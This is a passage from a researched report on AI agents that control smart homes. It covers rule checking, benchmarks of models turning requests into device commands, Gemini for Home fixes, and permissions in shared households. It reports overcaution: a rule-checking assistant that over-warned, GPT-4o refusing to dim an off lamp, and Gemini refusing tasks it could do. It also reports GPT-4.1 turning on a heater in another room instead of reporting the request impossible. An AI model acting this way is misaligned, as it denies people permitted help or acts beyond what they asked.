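where *F* means "at some point in the future", ¬ means "not", and "5 min ∗ unlocked" means that the door has been unlocked for more than five minutes. That template has no place for "at night", so choosing it would make the door lock itself during the day too. AutoTap also accepts properties that an expert writes directly in the notation, and the full version would be

¬F(night ∧ 5 min ∗ unlocked)

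where ∧ means "and". In words, the door is never unlocked for more than five minutes at night.

AutoTap checks a property against the home in stages:

1. It builds a model of the states the devices can be in and the events that move them from one state to another. These events include the weather, people's actions and the existing rules.
2. It uses the model to find sequences of events that break the property. Ben's arrival at 22:30, followed by no further change to the lock, is one of them.
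3. It looks for the steps at which the home passes from keeping the property to breaking it. For the door, this is the five-minute mark.
4. It adds or changes a rule so that the home avoids such a step or immediately leaves the bad state. Locking the door at the five-minute mark does this.

The new rules must guarantee the property without blocking behavior that already satisfied it. A rule that always kept the front door locked would satisfy the property but shut Ben out, so AutoTap would reject it.

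The wording of the property matters. If Ana leaves out the five minutes and says "the door should never be unlocked at night", the unlocking rule breaks the property. AutoTap can repair this by stopping the rule from running at night, but Ben would then have to enter his code in the dark.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 78 people, who used either an ordinary rule-making screen or AutoTap's property screen. Each person was given seven tasks drawn at random from 14. A larger share of people succeeded with properties on all 14 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on five, which generally needed several rules to cover every case. In one of the five, a robot vacuum kept getting stuck on the cord of an open curtain. Preventing this takes two rules, one for when the vacuum starts while the curtain is open and one for when the curtain opens while the vacuum is running.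 Fewer than 5 percent of the people writing rules wrote both, while more than 55 percent of those using properties solved the task.

The two groups often performed about the same when one rule was enough. The researchers also based the tasks partly on properties that people had asked for, which probably favored AutoTap. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using properties for wishes like Ana's, which need several rules, than for using them for everything.

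AutoTap produced rules for 157 of 158 sets of correct properties from the study, and it repaired 23 of 25 programs in which the researchers had planted faults. When properties contradicted each other, it reported that no rules could satisfy them all. But its guarantee holds only for its model, which assumes that every action succeeds immediately. A real lock may jam, or extend its bolt while the door is open.

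### Choosing the right property

People also make mistakes with properties. McCall and colleagues surveyed 447 people with smart-home experience, 174 of whom worked with templates from AutoTap and a similar tool. Most could choose a suitable template; 91 percent did so for a goal about when lights should blink, and 71 percent for a goal about how long.

Filling in the blanks was harder, and success varied with the goal:

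| Goal | Filled in the template correctly |
|---|---|
| Close the windows when it rains | 74 percent |
| Keep the dryer off until 17:00 | 51 percent |
| Keep the room below 73°F (23°C) at night | 28 percent |

Success also depended on the template. For the window goal, 98 percent succeeded with "I [always/never] want __", but only 37 percent did with "__ and __ should [always/never] occur together". People seem to read "always occur together" as "if one, then the other", but in the software it means that neither may occur without the other. In AutoTap's study, some people made the same mistake and wrote properties that would have started the vacuum every time the curtain opened.

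People may also struggle to think of a property like the one the door needs. In AutoTap's first survey, half the participants saw no example statements, and durations made up 0.9 percent of what they wrote, compared with 7.5 percent for those who saw examples. A household writing its own list may never include "for more than five minutes", but it may well recognize the idea when an agent suggests it.

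The other 273 people in McCall's survey looked for patterns known to cause trouble in sets of rules. After reading a definition and an example, they chose which of four sets contained the pattern, so a guess would be right a quarter of the time. About half found the rules that could run at the same time and do opposite things, the pattern closest to Ana's lock rules. Only 37 percent spotted one rule triggering another. People didn't always object to these patterns, and only 41 percent said they would always want to avoid rules with opposite effects. A tool that banned conflicts would therefore remove some automations that people want.

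The same participants also repaired faulty sets of rules with different amounts of help. When a rule was missing, a description of when it was needed helped most. With that description, 73 percent wrote the right rule in one scenario and 50 percent in the other. When told only that a rule was missing, 62 and 19 percent succeeded. A complete history of events did no better, at 57 and 20 percent. For Ana, the message "someone comes home after 22:00 and nothing locks the door again" would probably be more useful than a log of the evening.

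Previous experience with automations made little difference to how well people did on most of these tasks, so the makers of an agent can't assume that people will learn to avoid the errors through practice.

### Thermostats

In McCall's survey, people did worst with temperature in two tasks, filling in templates and repairing a faulty rule. Only 53 percent fixed the temperature rules, compared with 80 percent for a door lock and 84 percent for lights linked to a smoke alarm. When a rule was missing altogether, however, people did better with temperature than with a window.

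Part of the difficulty may be that people misunderstand how heating works. *When Mental Models Grow (C)old* (2020), an article about home heating automation, compares this with pushing a revolving door to speed it up, which can trigger a mechanism that stops it. People commonly make the mistake of setting a thermostat to 28 degrees hoping to reach 20 sooner. In a simple on/off system, the room warms at the same rate and then gets too hot.

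A thermostat that learns from its users could build this misunderstanding into its schedule. It records that someone chooses 28 degrees on cold mornings, but not that they wanted to reach 20 degrees quickly. A personal agent that infers standing preferences from what a household does could make the same mistake. Ana can correct a rule she wrote, but she may not know that a learned one exists.

A temperature rule also revealed a limitation of AutoTap. The original rule turned the thermostat down whenever it went above 80°F. The researchers changed the rule to set the thermostat to 81°F, so it kept triggering itself. AutoTap missed the fault because it ignores states that the home only passes through while one rule triggers the next.

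### An assistant that checks rules

Language models can also help find mistakes in rules, because they can discuss them in ordinary language. *SecureTAP* (Di Serio, Gallo and Paternò, 2025) describes an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that helps people write rules and checks each one before saving it. It checks for six kinds of risk, including conflicts between rules and mistakes in setting up devices. For example, when someone asked it to turn off the alarm whenever their phone joined the home Wi-Fi, the assistant warned that a thief with the phone could get in and suggested requiring a second proof of identity.

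Fifteen volunteers wrote rules for five scenarios with the assistant's help. Before and after, they wrote two rules on their own. For the rule to air the house in hot weather, the number who included a safety condition, such as checking that someone was home, rose from one to ten. For the rule to turn off the lights and lower the blinds when everyone was out, it rose only from one to three.

One of the five scenarios, in which the windows open on a hot day, closely resembled the airing task, but none resembled the blinds task. Participants may mostly have remembered the warnings they had just seen. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers counted just sending a notification as a safety condition. The study is therefore weak evidence that people learned to write safer rules in general, but it suggests that a warning at the right moment can change the rule someone is writing.

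The assistant also warned too much. It sometimes listed several problems with a rule that already included precautions, and people sometimes ignored its advice. A newer model than GPT-4o might choose its warnings better. Unlike AutoTap, a language model can raise a risk that nobody has mentioned, such as a stolen phone, but it might miss the same risk the next time. AutoTap gives a firm answer, but only about properties that somebody has stated. A personal agent could combine the two by having the model suggest properties and ordinary code check them.

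### What changes when the agent writes the rules

Studies of people's mistakes can't give error rates for agents, but the causes of those mistakes suggest which ones agents will still make. Misspelled settings and misplaced quotation marks should become rare, because models are good at following a format and a platform can reject a malformed rule. A platform can also easily reject rules that join two events or two states. An agent will probably include a step to turn the porch light back off, because turning a light on and later off is such a common pairing, but it may also add a reversal that nobody wanted.

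Conflicting and chained rules are more likely to remain. Ana's home may have rules in Google Home, Alexa and the lock maker's app, and Palekar and colleagues noted that no single platform has access to all of them. An agent connected to only one of these services could write a good rule that conflicts with a rule in another. Chains that depend on physical effects, like the heating that leads to an open window, are hard to predict even with access to every rule.

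Missing triggers and missing actions will also remain, because they depend on facts that Ana hasn't mentioned. Suppose the agent adds the five-minute lock rule. At 23:00 Ana takes out the trash, stops to talk to a neighbor, and is locked out, even though the rule satisfied its property. A capable agent might anticipate this and ask, but it can't deduce from "keep the door locked at night" whether Ana carries her phone to the trash cans. Rules that leak private information or respond to strangers' messages also remain possible.

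Someone who writes a rule knows that it exists, but someone who delegates to an agent may not, because the agent can create a rule from a passing remark. A user who says "make sure the door's locked tonight" may mean only that night, while the agent sets up a rule that runs for years.

### The requirement for instructions

Before an agent saves a lasting rule, it should tell the person that it is creating one and what condition the rule will maintain, and ask about one or two cases where the answer isn't obvious. Ordinary program code should then check the new rule, together with the home's other rules, against the requirements the household has stated. If the check fails, the agent should describe the situation in which the rules would violate a requirement.

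Experiments, surveys and rules in real use give strong evidence that people overlook cases. AutoTap's experiment gives good support for stating properties when a wish needs several rules, but it took place online rather than in people's homes. Asking about specific cases is sensible but still needs testing.

Ana's household needs only a short list of properties to start with: the front door is never unlocked for more than five minutes at night, and the heating is never on while a window is open. The agent should suggest others as it learns which devices the home has, and it should ask about the trash before it turns on the five-minute rule.

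## Checking how the agent turns requests into device commands

Even if a household limits an agent's access and sets good rules, the agent can still turn on the wrong heater in response to a simple request. Many household requests are for a single action, such as dimming a lamp, but even these pass through several steps before a device responds.

### From a spoken request to a command

Suppose Ana tells the kitchen speaker, "Warm up the study before Mia's lesson at five."

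1. Software turns the sound into text. If the speaker stops listening too soon, the model may receive only "warm up the study".
2. The model works out the goal. "Warm" is vague, so it has to choose a temperature or ask for one.
3. It picks a device. The living room may have a heater too.
4. It checks that the request is possible. If the study has no heater, the agent should tell Ana so instead of turning on another one.
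5. It writes the command in a form the device accepts. Some heaters must be on before they will take a temperature.
6. It chooses a time. If the heater starts at 17:00, Mia has her lesson in a cold room, and if it starts at 5:00, it warms an empty one.
7. The command takes effect, sometimes on other devices as well. The heater might overload a circuit that the dryer is using, or the warmer room might set off a rule that opens the window.

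A mistake at one step can pass through all the later ones because the wrong command can still name a real device and a valid setting, such as the living-room heater at 21 degrees. Researchers have tested the middle steps in simulated homes using written requests, so their scores leave out errors in recognizing speech.

### Requests with an impossible part

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices, and more than 170,000 instructions for them, written with the help of GPT-3.5. Some instructions are impossible because they name a device the home doesn't have or a function the device doesn't have. The hardest kind mixes possible and impossible parts, such as "turn off the study lamp and start the air purifier in the storage room" when the storage room has no purifier. The model must carry out the first part and report an error for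 the second.

The best of 13 models overall was OpenAI's o3-mini, after the researchers showed it four worked examples. These are its scores from May 2025:

| Request | Whole request handled correctly |
|---|---|
| One possible command | 84 percent |
| One impossible command | 88 percent |
| Several possible commands | 58 percent |
| Several impossible commands | 64 percent |
| A mixture | 38 percent |

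A mixed request contains about six commands on average, and one mistake fails the whole request. HomeBench also reports the F1 score, which gives partial credit. It combines precision *P*, the share of the model's commands that were right, with recall *R*, the share of the required commands that it produced:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a request needs six commands and the model issues six but gets only five right, it scores 83 percent on F1 and zero on success. On mixed requests, o3-mini had an F1 score of 86 percent. If that is roughly its chance of getting one command right, its chance of getting all six right is about 0.86⁶, or 40 percent, which is close to its actual success rate of 38 percent. Most of the difficulty may therefore come from the number of commands rather than the mixture.

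Some of the lowest scores exaggerate the problem. GPT-4o failed every request made up of several impossible commands when given no examples, but handled 62 percent when given four. When Li and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's errors, about a third involved formatting, such as quotation marks around a setting, which a product could easily tolerate. Other errors would matter in a home, such as when GPT-4o sent a command to a nonexistent air purifier or refused to dim a lamp to 50 percent because the lamp was off.

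In October 2026, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six models on 250 of the mixed requests. The best F1 score was 89.9 percent, from a Grok 4 model whose instructions the researchers had tuned automatically on examples from the benchmark. The fair comparison is with o3-mini's F1 score of 86 percent, rather than with the 38 percent figure. The margin of error was up to 6.2 points, so there may have been no improvement.

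They also wrote 50 cases in which something in the home had failed, such as a power cut, a cloud outage or conflicting readings from two sensors, and used 25 of them for testing. F1 scores ranged from 33 to 49 percent across all models and methods. With so few cases, most differences between the methods could be due to chance, and an agent could lose points for a sensible repair that differed from the expected one. Even so, these scores don't justify letting an agent repair a home unsupervised after a power cut.

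### Requests that depend on time and temperature

HomeBench compares the model's commands with a list of correct ones, so it can't show whether they had the intended effect, such as warming a room. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home that changes as devices run. For example, an air conditioner cools a room over several minutes, and two cool it faster than one. The simulator can also speed up time to show whether a scheduled command worked.

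The benchmark has 600 episodes, half of them with requests that the agent should recognize as impossible. For possible requests that change something in the home, the simulator checks the final state and also whether the agent looked up the room's devices first, so a lucky guess doesn't count. The March 2026 version covers 18 models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best overall:

| Request | Possible | Impossible |
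|---|---|---|
| Set a named device | 86 percent | 92 percent |
| Respond to a vague complaint, such as "it feels sticky" | 80 percent | 50 percent |
| Act at a set time | 60 percent | 100 percent |
| Act when an appliance finishes | 72 percent | 92 percent |
| Coordinate two appliances | 56 percent | 44 percent |

Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so most could be off by ten points or more, but the pattern is still clear enough. A request that names a device and a setting leaves little room for error, while one that involves timing also requires a calculation, which the agent often gets wrong.

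GPT-4.1, an older model, mishandled impossible requests in two ways. When the request was a vague complaint, it usually noticed the problem but then did something unhelpful. In one case, the kitchen had no heat pump, so it turned on the one in the living room. It usually failed to notice when the times in a request were contradictory. If someone says "It's six now, right? Turn the light on in five minutes, at 6:05" and it isn't six, the agent should point this out. GPT-4.1 did so in 12 percent of such episodes and GPT-5.1 in all of them.

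Timing is difficult partly because the agent doesn't find out when it has made a mistake. When an agent sends an invalid command to a device, it gets an error message and can try again. In tests of four models, over 40 percent of the successes with named devices came after at least one rejected command. But when an agent schedules a command, it gets only a confirmation that the schedule exists, and no error if the command fails an hour later.

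Seo and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to review its own failed schedules before and after they ran. The model recovered from 8 percent of failures when the schedule used set times, 19 percent when it depended on an appliance finishing, and none when it coordinated two appliances. When the simulator reported that the schedule had failed, the recovery rate rose to between 56 and 67 percent. An agent's own review is therefore a weak safeguard, but a reliable failure report helps much more.

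The benchmark's scheduling tool accepts only clock times. To turn off the lights when the dishwasher finishes, the agent has to predict the finishing time, and if someone paused the dishwasher, the lights would go off too early. In a real home, a rule triggered by the end of the dishwasher's cycle would be safer.

GPT-5.1 was accurate but slow. It took 79 seconds on average to set a named device and about two minutes to schedule something for a set time, while GPT-4.1 took 23 and 27 seconds. Few people would wait over a minute for a lamp to respond, so a product may use a faster but less accurate model.

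### Larger homes and newer models

*SMH-Bench*, from June 2026, has 1,100 tasks and includes newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with an average of 85.2 percent when it could query the simulated home as it worked. When it received a summary of the home and answered in one go, its score fell from 95 percent in small homes, with five or six devices on average, to 84 percent in a home with 135, where there are more wrong devices to pick.

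Showing the model only the rooms that seem relevant can hide the device it needs. When Li and colleagues tried this with a Qwen model, the search often returned the wrong rooms. The model got worse at handling possible requests and better at rejecting impossible ones, probably because more devices appeared to be missing.

Google moved Gemini for Home to Gemini 3.1 in May 2026, so of these scores, the Gemini 3.1 ones are the closest to how a product in people's homes performs, although that product may not use the Pro version. None of the tests covers models released since the summer. Today's best agents probably make fewer mistakes than the ones tested, but how many fewer is unknown.

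The tests also measure few effects on other devices. *SMH-Bench* checks that unrelated devices keep their settings, which catches an agent that turns off too much. SimuHome models the combined effect of devices on a room, but it mentions overloaded circuits and open windows only as possible extensions and does not include door locks.

### Faults in Gemini for Home

Gemini for Home first became available in October 2025. By late November, some users found it less helpful than Google Assistant, according to Android Central's *This Google Home update improves Gemini's voice assistant and simplifies AI descriptions*. The release notes from Google (2026) list later fixes, and many match faults from the simulated homes:

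| Date in 2026 | Fault that Google fixed or reduced | Step |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | "Turn off the kitchen" could affect more than the lights | Picking the device |
| March 2 | "Turn off all lights" could reach a person's other homes | Picking the device |
| March 2 and April 13 | Gemini cut people off while they were speaking | Hearing the request |
| May 5 | Gemini mixed up AM and PM when setting alarms | Choosing the time |
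| May 27 | Gemini refused tasks that it could do, such as controlling lights | Judging what is possible |

The kitchen fix handles unclear commands sensibly. Someone who wants the coffee machine off now has to ask for that, but a passing remark about the kitchen is less likely to switch off the freezer. Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements* links Google's fix to stop interrupting people to complaints from early users.

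Fixes continued through the autumn. In September, Oberoi reported a fix for background noise in *Gemini for Home is now better at hearing you in noisy rooms* (2026). In October, Google promised that Gemini would stop saying it had misunderstood commands nobody had given, according to Schenck's *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (2026). Google also improved direct control of compatible devices through its home hubs, which should make the devices respond faster and more reliably, as Oberoi reported in *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* (2026).

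Opinions of the product are mixed. TechRadar's *'I just hope this all gets fixed soon'* describes users criticizing Google for not fixing "missing and broken features". On November 12, Keverenge wrote that simple tasks, such as turning off the bedroom lights, were recurring headaches. Two weeks later, Keverenge's *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (2026) reported that faster responses were winning some users over.

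Complaints and release notes show which faults people have run into, but not how often. Google also uses Gemini to help write its release notes and warns that they may need correcting.

### Why lamps can tolerate errors that locks can't

No model reached 98 percent accuracy on simple commands in *SMH-Bench*. Even at that accuracy, an agent that carries out 20 commands a day would have about a 33 percent chance of making at least one error each day (1 − 0.98²⁰), assuming errors are independent. At 95 percent accuracy, the chance would be about 64 percent.

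Now suppose that 18 of the daily commands go to lamps and two to the front-door lock:

| | Lamps | Front-door lock |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in a year | 131 | 15 |
| A typical error | The wrong lamp comes on | The door stays unlocked |
| When someone notices | Usually at once | Perhaps the next morning |
| What it costs | Asking again | Possibly a burglary |

Ana would find 131 lamp errors annoying, but she can fix each one in a few seconds. Fifteen lock errors are more serious, even if most do no harm. For her to expect only one lock error in ten years, or 7,300 commands, the agent would need to be about 99.99 percent accurate.

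Real errors aren't independent, since a phrase that causes an error tonight will probably cause one again tomorrow. Ana might therefore have fewer days with errors, but more errors on those days. The expected number of errors in a year would be the same.

*SMH-Bench* has 150 simple-command tasks, which is too few to show that a model is accurate enough to control locks. A model that gets 2 percent of such commands wrong would still pass all 150 about one time in twenty. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in 7,300 would take about 22,000 tasks without a mistake. The safety of a lock therefore has to depend on something other than the model's test scores.

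### Asking when a request is unclear

An agent can often settle an unclear request by looking up information about the home. If only one room has a heater, for example, the agent doesn't need to ask which heater the user means. In *SMH-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61 percent of ambiguous requests when it answered in a single response from a summary of the home, and 91 percent when it could query the home and work step by step. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 73 to 92 percent under the same two conditions.

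Asking the user questions helped much less in SimuHome. Seo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for asking questions, encouraged it to use the tool, and had another model play the user. Success on vague requests rose only from 44 to 50 percent. GPT-4.1 asked a question in only ten of the 28 episodes that had failed before, apparently because it often didn't recognize that anything was unclear.

That experiment probably understates how much clarifying questions can help. GPT-4.1 often dimmed lights gradually over two or three seconds, and the simulator checked them before they had finished dimming. Waiting three seconds before checking raised the model's original score from 44 to 62 percent, so some failures came from the timing of the check rather than from misunderstood requests. Newer models may also be better at noticing ambiguity.

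The model shouldn't be solely responsible for deciding when to ask the user for clarification. If a search for "the heater" returns two devices, ordinary code can require the agent to ask which one the user meant before turning either on. Too many questions annoy users, and Google has worked on reducing unnecessary ones, so it makes sense to save them for facts the agent can't look up and mistakes that would matter.

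### Simulating before acting

Seo and colleagues propose that an agent first try its plan in a simulated copy of the home. It would speed up time, check whether the study was warm at 17:00 and revise the plan if it wasn't. They haven't tested this. The nearest evidence is that GPT-4.1 recovered much more often when it received a failure report, since a good simulation would supply the same report before anything went wrong.

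The copy would have to match the home, however. SimuHome updates a room's temperature every tenth of a second in two stages. It first adds the effects of all running devices to the current temperature to get *T̃*, and then moves the result slightly towards *b*, the temperature the room settles at when no device is heating or cooling it:

*T*(next) = *T̃* + 0.00002 × (*b* − *T̃*)

With the heating off, the gap between the room and *b* shrinks by 0.002 percent at each update, so it halves in about 58 minutes. A room at 20 degrees that settles at 10 would cool to 15 within an hour. A well-insulated house holds its heat much longer, so an agent relying on these defaults would start the heating at the wrong time. Seo and colleagues intended the equations to give agents realistic kinds of problems, not to predict a particular house. The settings can be changed, but somebody would have to fit them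 to Ana's study.

Simulation looks most useful for schedules and for plans that involve several devices. For a lamp it would only add delay.

### A fixed check between the model and the device

Fixed enforcement can also catch bad commands. The simulator in *SMH-Bench* has a basic version of this, in which ordinary code checks that the device has the requested operation and that the value is of the right type and within range before a command changes anything. This would stop a command to a missing air purifier or a setting of 210 degrees. The check also gives the agent an error message, and SimuHome's agents often used such messages to correct themselves.

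A basic check can't detect a valid command that the person didn't want. Turning on the living-room heat pump to warm the kitchen would pass. So would unlocking the back door when Ben asked for the front, because both locks exist and can be unlocked.

For risky devices, the code that checks the agent's commands needs limits that the household has set in advance. For example, it could always let the agent lock the front door but block it from unlocking the door at night, however the model interprets the request. It could ask someone for approval in the remaining cases. The code can also read the lock's state a few seconds after a lock command and alert someone if the door is still unlocked.

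These limits reduce the harm from errors without making the model more accurate. If the model misunderstands one lock command in 50, but the software blocks every unlock command at night, none of those misunderstandings can unlock the door during those hours. The drawback is that Ben will sometimes have to use his code even when the agent understood him correctly.

### The requirement for device commands

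Before a command reaches a device, ordinary program code should check that the device exists and accepts the command, and that the household's limits allow it. The agent should look up the state of the home, ask the user to clarify if the request still has more than one reasonable meaning, and say when a request is impossible instead of choosing a substitute. After a scheduled command is due, the code should check the result and report any failure.

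There is strong evidence that agents make these mistakes, but the error rates are already out of date. The evidence for having the agent look things up and report failures comes from a few experiments in simulated homes. Fixed limits on locks need less evidence from tests because they work no matter how often the model is wrong.

In Ana's home, the agent can control the lamps with only the basic check. It can change the heating within a range that she and Ben choose, say 16 to 22 degrees. Once it has access to the front door, the agent can lock the door at any time, but unlocking it should never depend on the model's interpretation alone.

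## Deciding whose instructions count in a shared home

Limits on heating and locks are set as if everyone in the home agrees on them. Ana and Ben agreed to keep the heating between 16 and 22 degrees, but in the evening Ben wants the living room at 23 and Ana wants it at 19. Mia can also talk to the kitchen speaker, and Jo likes to turn the heating down while cleaning. When their requests conflict, the agent has to pick one, combine them or ask, and most products give it little basis for choosing except that the account is Ana's.

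### One account, several people

Home systems usually start with an owner who gives other people access. *To Share or Not to Share*, by Alghamdi, Park and colleagues, examined how 13 systems, including Apple Home, Alexa and Google Home, let an owner share devices with people outside the household. The owner could start sharing in all 13, but the other person could request access in only two.

People who live together often don't set up separate accounts. In *Optimistic Access Control for the Smart Home*, Malkin, Luo and colleagues asked 551 people how they shared their smart devices, and 64 percent used a single account for everyone.

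If Mia and Ben use Ana's account, their commands look the same as hers to an agent connected to it. The agent would give Mia all of Ana's permissions, and it might save Ben's taste for warm rooms as Ana's. People also overwrite each other's settings. Sikder, Babun and colleagues surveyed 72 people, most of them under 35, for *Who's Controlling My Device?*, and 64 had needed to revisit a device's settings after someone else at home changed them.

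Separate accounts would help the agent tell who is asking, but the household would still have to decide what each person may do.

### Wishes depend on the person and the action

In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) surveyed 425 people online about what they would want others to control in their home. Each person considered one of 22 capabilities, which were single actions such as playing music or seeing whether a door is locked. For each of six relationships (a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbor), they chose whether that person should be able to use the capability always, sometimes or never.

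The answers differed widely between capabilities of the same device. On average, 33 percent would never let the other person play music on a voice assistant, while 60 percent would never let them order online with it. With a smart lock, 26 percent would never let others answer the door, but 77 percent would never let them delete the lock's log. People can't express these preferences through a permission that covers a whole device, such as "Mia may use the kitchen speaker".

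The relationship mattered just as much:

| Person | Average share who would always allow a capability |
|---|---|
| Spouse | 93.5 percent |
| Visiting relative | 18.1 percent |
| Babysitter | 10.3 percent |
| 8-year-old | 8.3 percent |
| Neighbor | 0.7 percent |

Teenagers got more freedom than young children on 12 of the 17 capabilities that applied to both. Many answers also depended on the situation. People often wanted visitors to control lights only while in the house, and some would let a babysitter answer the door because the parents would be out.

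He and colleagues used the most common answers to suggest default permissions. Under these defaults, anyone at home could adjust the lights, a spouse could do everything except delete logs, and visitors could never use locks, doors or cameras. Defaults would save people a lot of work, but the rule for visitors would shut out Jo, who lets herself in with a door code. The six relationships they studied didn't include cleaners.

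About 19 people answered for each capability, so the figures for any one capability are rough, though the overall pattern is more reliable. The situations were also imaginary, and people may want a control in a survey but not use it at home.

### A month with controls that few people used

For *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (2019), Zeng and Roesner built a phone app for controlling a smart home and gave it to seven households in the Seattle area, with 19 active participants, for about a month. Each person had their own identity in the app and a role as administrator, child or guest. A household could restrict a device to certain people, or to people who were at home or near the device. It could also let a child use a device only when an authorized adult was nearby. Someone without permission could send a request for an administrator to approve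 or deny.

Most households tried the restrictions in the first few days and then went back to the least restrictive settings. Only one group of roommates kept device restrictions, which stopped them from controlling the lights in each other's bedrooms. They found this comforting, but none of them tried to break the rule.

People most often left the controls unused because they trusted the people they lived with. Couples, roommates and some parents already had an understanding about who did what. Restrictions also got in the way, because people who had forgotten to turn off the lights wanted to do it from outside the house much more often than they wanted to stop someone else from doing so.

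Complexity discouraged others. Participants asked for location limits that could differ from person to person, and the researchers added them. Each device then had three options per person instead of three in total, so this control alone would have 168 options in a home with four people and 14 devices. One mother who had wanted several restrictions never set them up, and another never added the nanny she had wanted to restrict.

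Most of the households in the study were cooperative and included an enthusiast, and many of their new devices were lamps. The study therefore provides little evidence about homes where people don't trust each other, or about whether families would leave the controls for a front door unused. It does show that a permission system is of little use if the household has to fill in a large grid before it works.

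Kraemer, Chalhoub and colleagues (2023) followed six British families for at least six months each and came to a similar view in *It becomes more of an abstract idea, this privacy*. The families worked out their roles as they went along, and they used rules mostly to explain what they were already doing. Products that required fixed roles at the start were a poor fit for this way of working.

An agent could turn a sentence such as "Mia can change the lights but not the heating" into a permission, much as AC4A does for calendars, so that the household doesn't have to work through a grid of options. But informal understandings may work less well with an agent than with a shared app. Ana can usually work out that Ben turned up the heating and complain to him, but if an agent does it because of something Ben mentioned last week, it may be unclear whom to ask.

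### Who ends up in charge

The person who sets up a home's devices tends to gain influence over everyone else in the household. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) found, according to Zeng and Roesner's summary, that the more technically skilled members of a household could use more of the devices' functions, knew more about what the devices and other people were doing, and could restrict what others did. This imbalance can arise unintentionally, for example when a new thermostat needs an app that only one person has installed.

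*We Just Use What They Give Us* calls the people who add new functions "pilot users" and the rest "passenger users". A survey and interviews suggested that this split is common in shared homes. The homes came to reflect the pilots' values, which made it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives.

In Zeng and Roesner's study, one woman gave her husband the "child" role because he had accidentally paired some devices several times. The role stopped him from changing the rooms and permissions. Her reason was practical, but an adult lost a say in how his own home worked. Sometimes the product itself restricts what a resident can change. A participant in *Control in Context* (2026) reported that his wife couldn't change a routine if he had added it in a particular app.

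An agent could reduce the gap, since Ben can ask for a change in ordinary words without learning Ana's apps. In Zeng and Roesner's study, a grandmother who never installed the app controlled the home through an Amazon Echo. But an agent that takes instructions mainly from Ana will learn mainly what Ana likes, and it may apply her preferences to decisions nobody has asked her about. An abusive partner can use the same advantage to coerce the other partner.

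### Priority

The simplest way to settle conflicting instructions is to rank the people who give them. Sikder and colleagues built this into Kratos+, a system that gives each person a priority and checks commands against the household's policies. If a host blocks use of the lock after midnight and a lower-priority guest asks to use it at 3 a.m., the request fails.

Giving one person's instructions priority over another's is quick and predictable, and ordinary program code can enforce it. It suits conflicts in which one person has more authority, as when a parent limits use of the oven. It also works when nobody is available to answer a question.

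However, a single ranking is too crude for a whole home. In the survey by He and colleagues, visiting relatives generally got slightly more access than babysitters, but the order reversed for live camera video. Fifty-seven percent of respondents would never let a visiting relative see it, compared with 33 percent for a babysitter, who might need it to look after a child. A household would need a separate ranking for each kind of action, which brings back the grid of options.

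Ranking also doesn't resolve conflicts between two adults with equal standing, unless the agent favors whoever owns the account. Not everyone wants the higher-ranked person to win automatically. When Sikder and colleagues asked about a conflict with someone of lower priority, 46 percent of respondents said they would reject that person's policy, but 35 percent would first ask the higher-ranked person to accommodate it.

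### Negotiation by software

Kratos+ also looks for compromises. Each person states an acceptable range, such as 65 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit, and the software compares the ranges for the same device:

1. If the ranges overlap and the people have equal priority, Kratos+ uses the overlap and notifies both.
2. If they overlap but the priorities differ, it starts with the higher-ranked person's range and offers that person the overlap.
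3. If they don't overlap and the priorities differ, the higher-ranked person's range applies.
4. If they don't overlap and the priorities are equal, Kratos+ proposes a range halfway between the two. If either person refuses, an administrator decides.

Negotiation is most useful when people state only their favorite setting and haven't noticed another they could all accept. Sikder and colleagues tested Kratos+ with 43 smart-home users in 14 groups, who set policies for lights, locks, cameras and a thermostat. The paper's results table lists 247 sets of policies, with 171 conflicts between people's demands. In 97 of these conflicts (57 percent), the ranges people demanded overlapped. The abstract gives larger totals of 337 policies and 231 conflicts.

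Kratos+ resolved every conflict, meaning that it produced a policy the devices could follow. This took an average of 0.2 to 1.2 seconds, depending on the scenario. Participants rated the system 4.6 out of 5, but they were playing roles they had chosen and didn't have to live with the results. The test shows that software can apply such rules reliably, but it gives little evidence that families would find the outcomes fair.

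Some of the rules also look doubtful for particular devices. For a device with only two settings, such as a lock, Kratos+ settles a conflict between equals by majority vote. If Ana and Ben disagree, neither has a majority, and if Mia had a vote, she and Ben could leave the front door unlocked while Ana slept.

### Access first, review later

Malkin and colleagues studied a more trusting approach, which they call optimistic access control. Someone in the home can start using a device by entering a code displayed near it. Existing users get a notification and can have the access withdrawn. The same idea applies to recordings and logs. A person can view them, but anyone whose data they view finds out.

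This means the household doesn't have to predict who will need what. A visiting grandparent can turn on a lamp without an account, and Ana can step in if something goes wrong. This approach relies on people caring what the others think, as people who live together usually do.

In surveys of 604 people in total, about a fifth preferred this approach on average, and the share varied by device and task. For controlling devices, 25 percent chose it for appliances and 14 percent for cameras, while a single shared account was the most popular choice overall. For viewing data from cameras, locks and security systems, this approach was the most popular option. These were stated preferences, and none of the participants had tried the approach.

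Review comes too late if the harm is immediate, as when a stranger unlocks the front door. Malkin and colleagues also expect review to fail with one-time visitors and abusive partners, who may not mind if the others find out. Review also depends on people reading their notifications, and there can be many. One participant in Zeng and Roesner's study received four whenever somebody walked through her front door.

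### Leaving it to the people

A household can also settle the matter itself, as most already do. Ben may be cold because he has a fever, or Mia may need quiet because she has an exam tomorrow. Family members know these things and often give way without a rule. *Multi-user conflict resolution mechanisms for smart home environments*, which proposes software for managing such conflicts, notes that people who live together can easily settle them through discussion. It also describes 2022 work by Garg and Cui that left conflicts over activities, values and preferences to the people involved, who compromised or negotiated.

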